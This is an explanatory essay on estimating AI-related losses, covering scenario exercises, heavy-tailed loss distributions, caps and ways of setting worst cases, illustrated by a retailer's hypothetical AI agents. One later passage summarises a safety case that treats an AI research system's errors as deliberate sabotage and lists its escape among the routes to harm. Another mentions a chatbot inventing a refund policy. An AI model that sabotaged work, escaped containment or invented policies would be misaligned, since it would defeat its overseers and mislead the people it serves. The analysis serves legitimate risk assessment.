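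The retailer could write a scenario in the same way. On a Friday evening in December, the supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent. The new version misreads dates, and nobody looks at the figures until Monday morning, 60 hours later. The finance team can work out the loss from this scenario. If December brings twice the usual number of requests, the agent handles about 13,700 in that time. If it gets 20% of them wrong and each error costs $1,000, the retailer loses $2.74 million.

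*Dark Speculation* proposes doing this for AI catastrophes in repeated rounds. One group writes a detailed scenario. A separate group of underwriters, the people who set terms and prices for insurers, estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The organisers add the result to the running total, publish it and commission another scenario. The total comes from a standard insurance model in which events arrive at random and each causes a random loss:

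expected loss per year = sum over event types of (events per year × average loss per event)

The sum includes only events that have happened or that someone has imagined. Each new scenario is meant to add one that nobody had imagined before.

A scenario that has a one in 50 chance of occurring each year and would cost $2 million adds $40,000 to the expected annual loss. In the paper's model, analysts who don't hold such exercises still think of the scenario some of the time. If they think of it 25% of the time, their estimate is $30,000 too low on average. But the model measures this shortfall against the underwriters' own estimate, not the true loss, which nobody knows. If the underwriters put the chance at one in 50 when it is really one in 5,000, the exercise makes the estimate of expected loss less accurate.

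The paper calls this danger "hyperanxiety". Its main safeguard is to separate the writers from the underwriters, who can then give a vivid but implausible story a very low probability. This works only if the underwriters are more sceptical than the writers. The model also treats disasters as independent, although Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may cluster, for example when several attackers use a newly discovered weakness.

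*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government set up a data call for AI. The existing terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond to its data call. The programme's 2026 scenario is already close to the subject, with terrorists crashing a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI disaster could be much larger, spread worldwide and set off others, but they reply that insurers already estimate many of the resulting kinds of damage, such as that from a cyberattack, whether or not AI is the cause.

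That argument supports estimates of severity, but setting a price also requires a probability. The Atlanta data call doesn't produce one, because insurers are asked to assume that the bomb has gone off. An AI version in the same form would show what a disaster might cost but not how likely it is. This weakens the essay's claim that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears, because an insurer who finds the story absurd has nowhere to say so. Asking for a probability as well, as *Dark Speculation* does, would fix this, though the answers would be far less reliable than the loss estimates. Terrorism cover depends on the government paying most of the losses above a threshold, so private insurers don't have to price the full range of extreme losses.

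### Where specialists disagree

The workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe dealt mainly with catastrophic misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Participants disagreed about how detailed a risk model should be. A detailed model can follow an attack step by step, but every step needs a number, and the numbers may depend on one another. Five parameters make ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten parameters make 45. Most current models treat the parameters as uncorrelated. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI that helps with one step of a cyberattack will probably help with others. Sceptics at the workshop doubted that the data could support much detail and feared that it would make the results look more accurate than they were.

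A second dispute is over how many scenarios an analysis must cover. Analysts can model only a few of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds on the risk. They can still use lower bounds to judge which of two safeguards prevents more harm, because both estimates leave out the same scenarios. But a lower bound is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, and there is no agreed test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough.

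Participants were also divided over using language models in place of human experts, who are scarce and expensive. Some studies have found that the models' risk estimates correlate strongly with those of people, but a model whose every estimate was ten times too low would still correlate perfectly with the truth. It is also circular to ask an AI how dangerous AI is. Perrier suggests something similar for filling gaps in data, with a prompt that asks for forecast errors from a system that is usually accurate "but occasionally produces large outliers". The outliers the model produces will reflect that wording, so an analyst who fits a distribution to them only recovers the assumption in the prompt.

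There was more agreement that analysts should build several models of the same risk and compare them. If the models rank the safeguards in the same order, a decision maker can have some confidence in that order even when their estimates of the total risk differ widely. But models that all leave out the same kind of failure can give similar estimates that are all too low.

The hardest problem is checking these models against events. Engineers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes being modelled haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead, such as by measuring how much better novice hackers do at a set challenge with an AI's help. The retailer can do this more easily than most. It could plant a harmless fault in the refund agent without telling the operations staff, and time how long they take to notice. If they took eleven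 days, the retailer would know that its expert's limit of nine was too low.

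## What happens to the three scenarios when losses are heavy-tailed?

If the head of operations had put the limit on the delay from a faulty update at eleven days instead of nine, PERT's formula would have raised the mean delay only from 3 days to 3.3. Misjudging the upper end of that range does little harm, because delays near it are rare and not much longer than the others. When losses are heavy-tailed, rare losses can make up most of the total, and the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios give almost no information about them.

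### The power law

The simplest heavy-tailed model is the power law, or Pareto distribution. It gives the probability that a loss X exceeds x:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for any x of at least m

Here m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail exponent. Losses above $10 million are a tenth as likely as losses above $1 million if α is 1, and a hundredth as likely if α is 2.

Sorting the losses into bands ($1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million and so on) shows how this affects the mean. Losses in each band are ten times as large as those in the band below, but 10^α times rarer. When α is 2, each band adds a tenth as much to the mean as the one below, so the mean is finite. When α is 1, every band adds the same amount, and because the bands go on forever, the mean is infinite. When α is below 1, each band adds more than the one below, so the mean is again infinite. The mean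 is finite only when α is above 1, and it then equals αm/(α − 1).

The variance, which measures how widely losses spread around their mean, depends on the squares of the losses. The squares grow a hundredfold from one band to the next, so the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. If α is 1.5, for example, losses have a finite mean of 3m, but the usual margin of error for an average isn't valid because it requires a finite variance.

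For α above 1, there is also a simple link between the two measures of the bad end:

expected shortfall = α/(α − 1) × value at risk

This holds because losses above any threshold follow a power law with the same exponent, with the threshold in place of m.

| Tail exponent | Expected shortfall, as a multiple of value at risk |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 or less | Infinite |

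If the retailer's value at risk is $1 million, its average loss in years when it loses more than that could be $1.5 million or $11 million, depending on the exponent.

### Two curves through the same two points

Suppose the retailer is considering a second AI agent, which would pay suppliers' invoices. Its analysts estimate a median loss of $100,000 a year and a 95th percentile of $1 million, or 1 and 10 in units of $100,000.

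A lognormal curve fits both figures exactly if the natural logarithm of the loss has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.40 (ln 10 / 1.645). A power law with α = 1 and m = 0.5 also fits exactly, since the chance of a loss above 1 is 0.5/1, or 50%, and the chance of a loss above 10 is 0.5/10, or 5%.

| | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| 90th percentile | 6 | 5 |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 10 |
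| 99th percentile | 26 | 50 |
| 99.9th percentile | 76 | 500 |
| 99.99th percentile | 180 | 5,000 |
| Mean | 2.7 | Infinite |

The one-in-10,000-year loss is about $500 million on the power law and $18 million on the other curve. The retailer can't tell which curve is right from the two scenarios, however carefully it estimates them, because both curves fit them exactly. Between the median and the 95th percentile, the power law gives slightly smaller losses, so it could look safer in ordinary years.

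The retailer's records probably wouldn't show which distribution is right either. A loss above $5 million occurs about once in 100 years under the power law and once in 385 under the lognormal, so 20 years of records would most likely include none in both cases.

Adding a worst-case scenario helps only if the analysts also estimate its probability. A loss of $50 million would be a one-in-1,000-year event under the power law, but a one-in-220,000-year event under the lognormal.

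The choice of curve matters less when the two scenarios are closer together. For a power law through a median and a 95th percentile, the exponent follows from the ratio between them:

α = 1 / log₁₀(95th percentile / median)

If the 95th percentile is 10 times the median, the exponent is 1, and any larger ratio gives an exponent below 1. The simulation of the refund agent had a median of $150,000 and a 95th percentile of $392,000, which gives an exponent of 2.4. Replacing its lognormal total with this power law would raise the mean only from $178,000 to $193,000, but it would raise the one-in-10,000-year loss from $1.3 million to $5.2 million. The choice of curve is a bigger problem for the invoice agent's analysts, because their estimate of the average annual loss depends on it.

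### Why past averages usually look too low

Under a bell curve, half of all losses are below the mean. Under a power law with exponent α and a finite mean, the share of losses above the mean is ((α − 1)/α)^α. In the familiar 80/20 pattern, where the largest 20% of losses make up 80% of the total, α is about 1.16 and about 90% of losses are below the mean.

An average over several years has a similar problem. A $100 million loss with a 1% chance of occurring each year adds $1 million to the expected annual loss, but 82% of 20-year records won't contain one. In the other 18%, these losses add at least $5 million a year to the average, which is far too much. The errors cancel out across many companies, but each company has only its own record, and most records give an average that is too low.

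If the mean is infinite, the average of the recorded losses never settles. With the invoice agent's power law, a typical average would be about 3.2 after 100 losses, 5.5 after 10,000 and 7.8 after a million. With the lognormal, the average would settle near 2.7. An analyst who saw the average rising might conclude that the agent was getting worse, when the average was rising only because a longer record is more likely to include a very large loss.

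Even a finite mean can take an impractical amount of data to estimate. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the number of observations needed for an average to be as stable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. Losses with a single heavy tail require 737 observations at a tail exponent of 1.5 and about 1.9 million at 1.25. Losses that follow the 80/20 pattern require at least 100 billion.

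The book also points out that a long run of small losses can't rule out a heavy tail, although one enormous loss can rule out a thin one. Its example is Argentina's stock market, where a single day's fall in August 2019 revealed a much heavier tail than the earlier data had suggested.

### How analysts measure a tail

Analysts can estimate the exponent from the largest losses alone. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, describe the standard tool, the Hill estimator. It takes the k largest losses and compares their logarithms with that of the smallest among them:

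estimated α = 1 / (average log of the k largest losses − log of the k-th largest)

If a company's five largest losses are 100, 40, 20, 12 and 10, the estimated tail index is 1.1. If the loss of 100 had been 30 instead, the estimate would be 1.5. That one change would reduce the expected shortfall from about eleven times the value at risk to three times.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly α/√k, so an analyst needs about 400 losses from the tail to estimate an exponent near 1 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. If the tail is the top 5% of losses, the analyst needs about 8,000 recorded losses in total.

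### Evidence from cyber losses

Insurers have much more data on cyberattacks and computer failures than on AI errors. Chen and Wang's survey of published estimates gives exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, similar to those for nuclear accidents. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined financial losses from 2008 to 2020 and found exponents mostly below 1 across business sectors. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted stolen identities instead and found an exponent of about 0.7. With an exponent below 1, the mean loss would be infinite if the power law continued without limit.

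The evidence for the power law itself is weaker. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes one study that fitted a power law to the size of data breaches and another that found a lognormal adequate, so the problem in the invoice agent example also occurs with real data.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) made the most recent estimate, using insurance claims, in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. A recent dataset lists 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years, too few to fit a tail reliably, so they studied smaller events that each affected at least two organisations. They used a language model to help find more than 150 of these "kittens" in claims from 2020 to 2024. They then fitted a power law to the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year, and extended it to larger events, much as Jones and colleagues extended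 a line through prompt scores.

Henderson and colleagues report that the probability of an event being at least a given size falls by a factor of five to seven for each tenfold increase in that size. This implies a tail exponent between log₁₀(5) and log₁₀(7), or about 0.70 to 0.85, and their best fit is 0.74. The paper gives this fit as 1.74 because it uses the exponent of the probability density, which is always one higher. An analyst who mistook 1.74 for the tail exponent would wrongly conclude that the mean was finite.

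They then estimated how often larger events would occur, measured against the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. To see how uncertain the estimates were, they resampled their data 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time.

| Size, relative to MOVEit | Average time between events | Standard deviation across fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 | 28 years | 40 years |
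| 100 | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 | 906 years | 4,486 years |

An event 100 times as large would cost $100 billion to $250 billion. Henderson and colleagues consider this a manageable risk for the insurance industry because five natural disasters have cost more than $100 billion in the past 20 years.

The figure of 206 years is too uncertain to be reassuring. It is an average of waiting times across fits, so the longest waits dominate it. Suppose two fits are equally plausible, one with an event every 50 years and the other with one every 362. The average wait is 206 years, but the average annual chance is 1.14%, or one event in 88 years. An analyst who entered 1/206 as the annual probability would understate the risk.

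The model also fits the historical record poorly. It predicts an event ten times the size of MOVEit about once in 28 years, but if MOVEit cost $1 billion, nine such events occurred between 1998 and 2026. Henderson and colleagues reply that 82% of catastrophic losses occurred by 2004 and that the count is sensitive to the assumed cost of MOVEit. Both points are reasonable, but if the frequency of large events changed that much after 2004, a rate estimated from five years of claims may not hold for the next two centuries.

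Their test also couldn't rule out a lognormal, which fitted slightly better on average. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst-case bound. That makes sense for a worst-case scenario, but a central scenario that uses the result should also show a lognormal estimate.

The exponent of 0.74 describes the number of victims, and the exponent for financial loss could differ. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches grow. If ten times as many victims meant only five times the loss, the exponent for financial loss would be about 1.06, just above the threshold of 1 for a finite mean.

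### Evidence from AI losses

None of these exponents comes from data on AI errors. An agent that pays invoices has some features of the systems behind cyber losses, such as shared software and fast automatic action, but its losses could have a different tail.

Data on AI losses is scarce, partly because of how insurers record them. According to Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, confirmed AI claims understate the true exposure because losses are hidden in cyber, liability and directors' policies. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI barely appear. The retailer deploys AI, so even a distribution that fits these cases well would mostly describe the losses of other parties.

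In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see signs that the largest AI losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements from Google's AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Wrongful-death suits against AI companies may also settle for millions. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if insurers and companies make little effort to control extreme risks.

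These examples show that a single AI error can be expensive, but they don't show that the tail is getting heavier. More incidents bring larger maximum losses even if the distribution stays the same. By Trout and colleagues' index, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, so there were about four times as many in 2025 as in 2023. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1, four times as many incidents typically make the largest loss four times as large. To show that the tail has changed, analysts would have to compare the sizes of losses from equal numbers of incidents.

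The same index suggests that incidents per use fell by about 80% over those two years. This would lower the retailer's error rate, but it doesn't determine the tail of its loss distribution. A system can make fewer errors and still have a higher expected loss if its rare errors become more expensive.

The best reason to expect heavy tails in AI losses is that many companies depend on the same models. Three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could cause losses at thousands of companies. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, which compares 55 types of AI threat with available insurance. They treat ordinary false outputs as independent errors with limited losses, and the failure of a shared model as neither independent nor limited. They based these ratings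 on judgement and public documents, not on a fitted loss distribution.

Trout and colleagues warn that insurers can't spread risk in the usual way if tails are heavy enough. For example, suppose the retailer splits the invoice agent's work between two independent agents, each of which causes half the loss that a single agent would have caused in the same year. Under the lognormal, the chance that the total exceeds $1 million falls from 5% to about 4%. Under the power law, it rises to about 5.5%, because there are now two chances of an enormous loss, and half of such a loss is often still more than $1 million.

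### Could a threshold create a heavy tail?

Perrier's logistics simulation assumed that extreme failures were possible. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive them from the way a system might fail. In this model, a control parameter, such as the computing power a system uses or the intensity of attacks on it, varies at random. Below a threshold the loss is zero, and above it the system jumps to a new state in which the loss can be very large.

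Whether this produces a heavy tail depends on how the loss behaves above the threshold. Suppose the loss grows as the cube of the amount by which the parameter exceeds the threshold. If that excess has a power-law tail with an exponent of 3, the loss has a power-law tail with an exponent of 1. If the excess follows a bell curve, however, the probability of large losses eventually falls much faster than under any power law. If the loss instead grows without limit as the parameter approaches the threshold from above, even a parameter that follows a bell curve gives the loss a power-law tail.

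Perrier's theorem mixes these two assumptions. It requires the excess needed for a given loss to shrink towards zero as the loss grows, but uses a formula in which the excess increases. The theorem therefore doesn't prove the general link it describes, although a corrected version would hold for particular cases. Perrier also doesn't specify what the parameter would be in a real AI system and presents no data. Engineers have a reason to look for thresholds, but they can't get an exponent for the retailer's analysis from this argument.

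### The reply that every loss has a limit

The main objection to this is that nobody can lose an infinite amount of money. The refund agent can approve at most 1,000,000 refunds of $1,000 in the year, so its refunds can't cost more than $1 billion. Insurance contracts have limits, and a company's owners usually can't lose more than they have invested. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) point out in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that any loss with an upper limit has a finite mean, even if the data seem to follow a power law with an infinite mean.

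The objection is correct, but it doesn't solve the retailer's problem, because the finite mean may depend heavily on the limit. If a power law with α = 1 stops at a cap H, its mean is:

mean = m × log(H/m) / (1 − m/H)

Here "log" is the natural logarithm. Similar formulas hold for other exponents. The next table gives the means when m is 0.5.

| Cap | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
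| 100 | 1.39 | 2.66 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.47 | 3.80 | 10.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 4.95 | 21.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 7.25 | 89.5 |
| None | 1.50 | Infinite | Infinite |

At an exponent of 1.5, the cap hardly affects the mean. At 1, each tenfold increase in the cap adds about 1.15 to the mean, and at 0.7, each tenfold increase roughly doubles it. For the invoice agent, with an exponent of 1, raising the cap from $100 million to $1 billion would raise the expected annual loss from $380,000 to $495,000. Under a heavy tail, analysts need a worst-case figure to calculate the expected loss, although they often treat the two as separate.

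A low cap can also make the choice of curve less important. With a cap of 100, or $10 million, the power law's mean is about 2.7, the same as the uncapped lognormal's.

The formula assumes that losses above the cap can't occur and spreads their probability over smaller losses. But if the agent can reach only $10 million in a bank account, an error that would have cost $50 million can still occur, but it costs $10 million. If such losses are counted at the cap amount, the invoice agent's mean loss would be $315,000 with a $10 million account and $545,000 with a $1 billion account. The retailer could therefore reduce its expected loss by keeping less money within the agent's reach, without making the agent more accurate.

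Taleb and Cirillo prefer to avoid a sudden cut-off at the cap. They stretch the scale of losses so that the cap moves to infinity, fit a power law to the stretched values and then convert the result back. With a cap of 1,000 and a negligible minimum loss, a loss of 10 becomes 10.05 and a loss of 900 becomes about 2,303. They call the resulting average the "shadow mean" because the data don't show it directly. Analysts still have to supply the cap when they use this method.

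Analysts can badly misjudge the largest possible loss if they infer it from past losses. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, studied 619 breaches that each exposed more than 50,000 personal records. Their simplest model had a tail exponent of 0.47 and capped a breach at 152 million records, which gave a mean of 3.1 million records per breach. Their preferred model let the cap grow over time and put it at a little over 200 million in 2015. But in 2017 Yahoo's parent company revealed that a 2013 breach had affected all 3 billion of Yahoo's accounts (DW, *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack*, 2017). That breach fell within the period Wheatley and colleagues studied, but nobody had disclosed it by then. If the simplest model's cap is raised to 3 billion and its exponent stays the same, the mean rises from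 3.1 million to about 15 million.

The number of accounts that Yahoo held would have been a safer cap than the largest breach on record. The retailer can likewise base its cap on the agent's payment limits and account balances, provided the agent can't get around them.

Caps on single losses also don't prevent a large total loss. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, with many capped contracts that cover the same source of risk. If an insurer covers 5,000 companies for $10 million each and they all use the same model, one defect could cost it $50 billion. The retailer's insurer might then be unable to pay, so a worst-case estimate that counts on the insurance would be too low.

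The retailer's loss may also be capped far below the total harm. If the invoice agent causes $300 million in losses and the retailer has only $100 million, the retailer's owners lose $100 million and its suppliers, lenders and customers bear the other $200 million. The retailer's analysts can reasonably use $100 million as the worst case for its owners, but a regulator would need to use the full $300 million.

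## How can a worst case be set when the ways of failing are not all known?

The retailer can set a worst case of $100 million for its owners because it knows how much money it has, and that figure holds whatever goes wrong with the invoice agent. But most worst cases are based on a particular accident, such as the refund agent's faulty update, so someone has to think of the accident first.

A worst case is harder to set for general-purpose AI. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that when a system can do tasks nobody designed it for, analysts struggle to anticipate all its uses, the people it might harm and how badly. Analysts can describe some failures without being able to estimate their probability. For example, before language models were in wide use, it was easy to foresee that people would trick them into writing malware, but hard to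 say how often. There are also failures that nobody has described. The invoice agent raises the same problem even though its job is narrow, because the model behind it can do much more than pay invoices.

### Four ways to set a worst case

The British government's National Risk Register lists 95 risks of national importance, and planners write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. In the river flooding scenario, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses essential services such as electricity for several weeks. Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the assessments.

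These scenarios are severe enough to be worth preparing for and mild enough for the country to afford the preparation. Worse outcomes are possible, and the guide acknowledges that a pandemic could infect more than half the population. Its definition doesn't specify how unlikely a version has to be before planners exclude it. The scenarios also aren't always remote, since the government puts the chance of the pandemic at 5–25% within five years, which is closer to a pessimistic scenario than to an extremely rare event.

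Recent events also affect what experts find plausible. The 2026 register has a new entry for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and its entry for a national power cut uses lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The government classes AI itself as a "chronic" risk, one that builds up over years, and assesses such risks by a separate method. Dan Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, gave the same classification in *Artificial Intelligence*, his February 2026 answer to a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include scenarios of losing control of AI.

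A rule can prescribe the worst case instead of leaving it to experts' judgement. The US regulations on chemical accidents (40 CFR 68.25) require the operator of a plant to assume that the largest quantity of a toxic substance in any one vessel or pipe escapes, and that a gas escapes within ten minutes. The operator may take into account a barrier that works without anyone or anything having to act, such as a wall around the tank, but not an alarm or a valve that has to close. Analysts who follow the rule should get similar answers, and they don't have to explain why the vessel broke. But the rule covers only one vessel at a time, so an explosion that ruptures three tanks could be worse than the official worst case.

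Analysts can also make a system as dangerous as they can and measure how dangerous it becomes. In 2025, before OpenAI released models that anyone could download and retrain, its researchers trained copies to be as capable as possible at hazardous biology and hacking. They found that the copies were still less capable than one of the company's closed models and added little to what other downloadable models could do. Such a test covers misuse by people with about the same skill and budget as the researchers. It does not cover accidents or better methods that someone may invent later, and it does not estimate how many people will attempt misuse.

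The fourth approach is to assume that every error does as much harm as possible. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. The imagined system does research for an AI company. It works in a sealed-off data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. Training keeps the system's error rate below some limit, but nobody can tell which errors will get past the checks or what they will do. The safety case therefore treats each error as the work of a highly skilled saboteur. The company is still safe if sabotage requires more bad actions than the system can take in one run.

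Suppose a system takes 10,000 actions per run, an average of 0.1% of them (10 actions) are bad, and sabotage requires 50 bad actions. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 50 or more in the same run is less than one in a billion billion.

The assumption removes the need to predict what each error will do, but it's useless where a single bad action could be catastrophic, and Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to settings where no single action could be. They also need a reliable upper limit on the error rate, which they don't think current techniques can provide. Runs must be isolated from one another, because otherwise five runs with 10 bad actions each would be enough for sabotage. They consider three routes to harm (false research, malicious code and the system's escape), so someone still has to establish that there are no others.

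These definitions can differ widely. Suppose the invoice agent pays 50,000 invoices a year and gets 1% of them wrong. It can pay up to $40,000 at a time from several accounts, the largest of which holds $10 million.

| How the analysts set the worst case | What they assume | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable worst case | The agent pays a week's invoices twice | $2 million |
| Pushed to the limit | Testers who try to steal through the agent take this much before the controls stop them | $4 million |
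| Prescribed accident | The largest account is emptied | $10 million |
| Every error does maximal harm | All 500 errors cost $40,000 | $20 million |

A report could label all four numbers "worst case", even though none of them covers the case where an agent gets into an account it was never meant to reach.

### When US agencies had to describe the worst

For several years, American law required worst-case analysis for some federal projects. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before they undertake major projects. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which oversaw these statements, issued a rule for cases where an agency lacked important information about a project's effects and couldn't get it, or could get it only at exorbitant cost. The agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk of going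 ahead without the information. If it went ahead, it had to include a worst-case analysis in the statement and indicate how likely the worst case was.

Yost (1983), in *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis*, objected to new guidance the council was proposing on the worst-case requirement. Yost, who had been the council's general counsel when it wrote the rule, argued that it applied only in "rare but important circumstances", when an agency was planning something that might do severe damage but did not know what the effects would be. Under the council's 1981 guidance, impact statements should at least alert the public and Congress to the known possible consequences.

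The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) believed the worst-case requirement had led courts to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", the principle that they need to examine only what is reasonable to examine. This could easily happen, since someone can make almost any worst case worse by adding another misfortune. *Amending CEQ's Worst Case Analysis Rule*, a law journal article, describes environmental suits as often tactical, with plaintiffs attacking an agency's procedure in the hope of delaying a project they disliked and getting the agency to reconsider. A requirement with no clear end would have helped them do this.

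The Council on Environmental Quality (1986) withdrew the requirement for a worst-case analysis. According to the Department of Energy's *CEQ Notice of Final Rulemaking* (2018), the new rule required agencies to disclose that information was missing and to obtain it unless the cost was exorbitant. If they couldn't obtain it, they had to evaluate the possible effects by generally accepted scientific methods. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes, but only those supported by credible scientific evidence rather than "pure conjecture". In a 1989 case about a proposed ski resort, the US Supreme Court confirmed that the National Environmental Policy Act itself had never required a worst-case analysis. The council withdrew all its regulations under the Act in 2025.

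For a well-studied hazard such as a dam, the 1978 and 1986 rules would probably have led to similar scenarios. They differ most for a new technology. An agency with no evidence of a catastrophic failure would have had to imagine one under the 1978 rule, but could leave it out under the 1986 rule. There may be no evidence of a new kind of failure until it happens, so the 1986 rule works least well for the hazards that are least understood. The 1978 rule had the opposite fault of letting in far-fetched scenarios. It relied on an indication of probability to keep them from getting too much weight, but an agency that didn't understand a project's effects had little to base a probability on.

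### What past losses can establish

Analysts can make some statements about extreme losses without choosing a lognormal, a power law or any other curve. They need only assume that cases are independent and that past and future losses come from the same distribution.

Suppose the retailer has records of n losses and expects m more. If no two losses are exactly equal, the largest of all n + m is equally likely to be any one of them, so the chance that it is a future loss is:

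chance of a new record = m / (m + n)

With 1,000 test cases and 1,000,000 uses, there is a 99.9% chance that a loss in use will exceed the largest loss in the test, so the largest test loss would be a poor choice of worst case. To have a 95% chance of not exceeding it, the retailer could use the system only about 50 times.

If ties are possible, the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of a new record. The refund agent can't pay more than $1,000, so if its test already included a wrong refund of $1,000, later refunds can equal that record but not exceed it. The formula also doesn't predict how large a new record will be. It could be 1% or a thousand times larger than the old one.

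Analysts can get a firmer result by bounding a high percentile instead of the maximum. The largest of n samples falls below the 95th percentile only if all n samples do, and the chance of that is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 samples this is 4.8%, so the largest is a 95% upper confidence bound on the 95th percentile. Higher percentiles need more samples. Nuclear engineers use this result, which goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks in the 1940s, to decide how many times to simulate a reactor accident.

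| Percentile | Samples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90th | 29 |
| 95th | 59 |
| 99th | 299 |
| 99.9th | 2,995 |

This is the same formula as for a test without errors, with "a loss above the percentile" in place of "an error". It also has the same weakness, because about 1,000 losses in a million uses would exceed the 99.9th percentile.

The retailer could use the 59-sample bound for the time its staff take to notice a fault. It would plant 59 harmless faults and take the longest delay as the bound. But the planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and they might not for long. After the first few, staff would be watching for them and would notice them sooner than a real fault on an ordinary weekend.

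### The worst distribution that fits the facts

When analysts know some facts about a loss but not its distribution, they can consider every distribution that fits those facts and report the worst one. In *Towards Machine Wald*, Owhadi and Scovel (2018) begin with a simple case in which a quantity can't be negative and its average is at most m. The chance that it reaches a higher value a is then at most m/a.

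Suppose the retailer knows only that the invoice agent's average annual loss is at most $200,000. The chance of losing $2 million or more in a year is then at most 10%, because losses that large in more than one year in ten would push the average above $200,000. The chance reaches 10% only if one year in ten costs exactly $2 million and the others cost nothing. The Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev solved problems of this kind in the nineteenth century, including one about the weight of a segment of a rod, and his student Andrei Markov supplied the proof.

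Owhadi and Scovel describe a general version called optimal uncertainty quantification. Analysts write down everything they know about the inputs and about how the system turns inputs into losses. A computer then finds the highest and lowest probability of a bad outcome among all the combinations that fit. Analysts can't justify a narrower range without more information. Infinitely many distributions can fit, but in many problems the computer only has to search those that put all their probability on a few values, as in the example of $0 and $2 million. Other problems are still too large to compute.

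The verdict depends on how the two bounds compare with the organisation's limit on the probability of a loss. The retailer, for example, might accept a 1% chance of losing $2 million or more in a year. If the upper bound is within the limit, the system is safe even in the worst case that fits the facts. If the lower bound is above the limit, the system is unsafe even in the best case. Otherwise, the facts are not enough to decide whether the system is safe.

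| What the retailer knows about annual losses | Highest possible chance of losing $2 million or more |
|---|---|
| The average is $200,000 | 10% |
| The standard deviation is also $300,000 | 2.7% |
| The distribution is also lognormal | 0.4% |

In the first two rows, the lowest possible chance is zero, so the verdict is "undecided". The agent passes only in the last row, where the retailer knows the shape of the curve. If the retailer has only assumed the shape, the 0.4% is not justified.

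This caution may lead the retailer to turn down a useful agent because of a distribution nobody believes in. A real agent won't cost exactly $2 million one year in ten and nothing in the other nine. A cruder method, which sets every input to its worst value at once, has drawn a similar complaint. Owhadi and Scovel report that some engineers find it "too pessimistic to be practical" because of the stacking problem seen in the refund agent's pessimistic column. Owhadi and Scovel present their own method as a middle way, since it can use whatever the analysts know about probabilities, including whether inputs are independent. If the analysts know very little, the bound is loose, and they can tighten it only by learning more.

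The bound is also only as reliable as the facts it is based on. Searching every distribution protects the retailer from choosing the wrong one, but all the distributions searched share the same assumed average of $200,000. That figure presumably comes from tests and records, so it leaves out any kind of failure missing from both. If the true average is $600,000, the bound should be 30%, not 10%.

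### Failures with a common cause

The false belief is often that errors are independent. In the example of the AI researcher, the chance of 50 bad actions in one run was less than one in a billion billion if the actions were independent. If nobody knows how they are related, the chance could be as high as 20%, which is the average of 10 bad actions per run divided by 50. This would happen if the system took no bad actions in four runs out of five and 50 in the fifth, perhaps because something in that run's task triggered them all.

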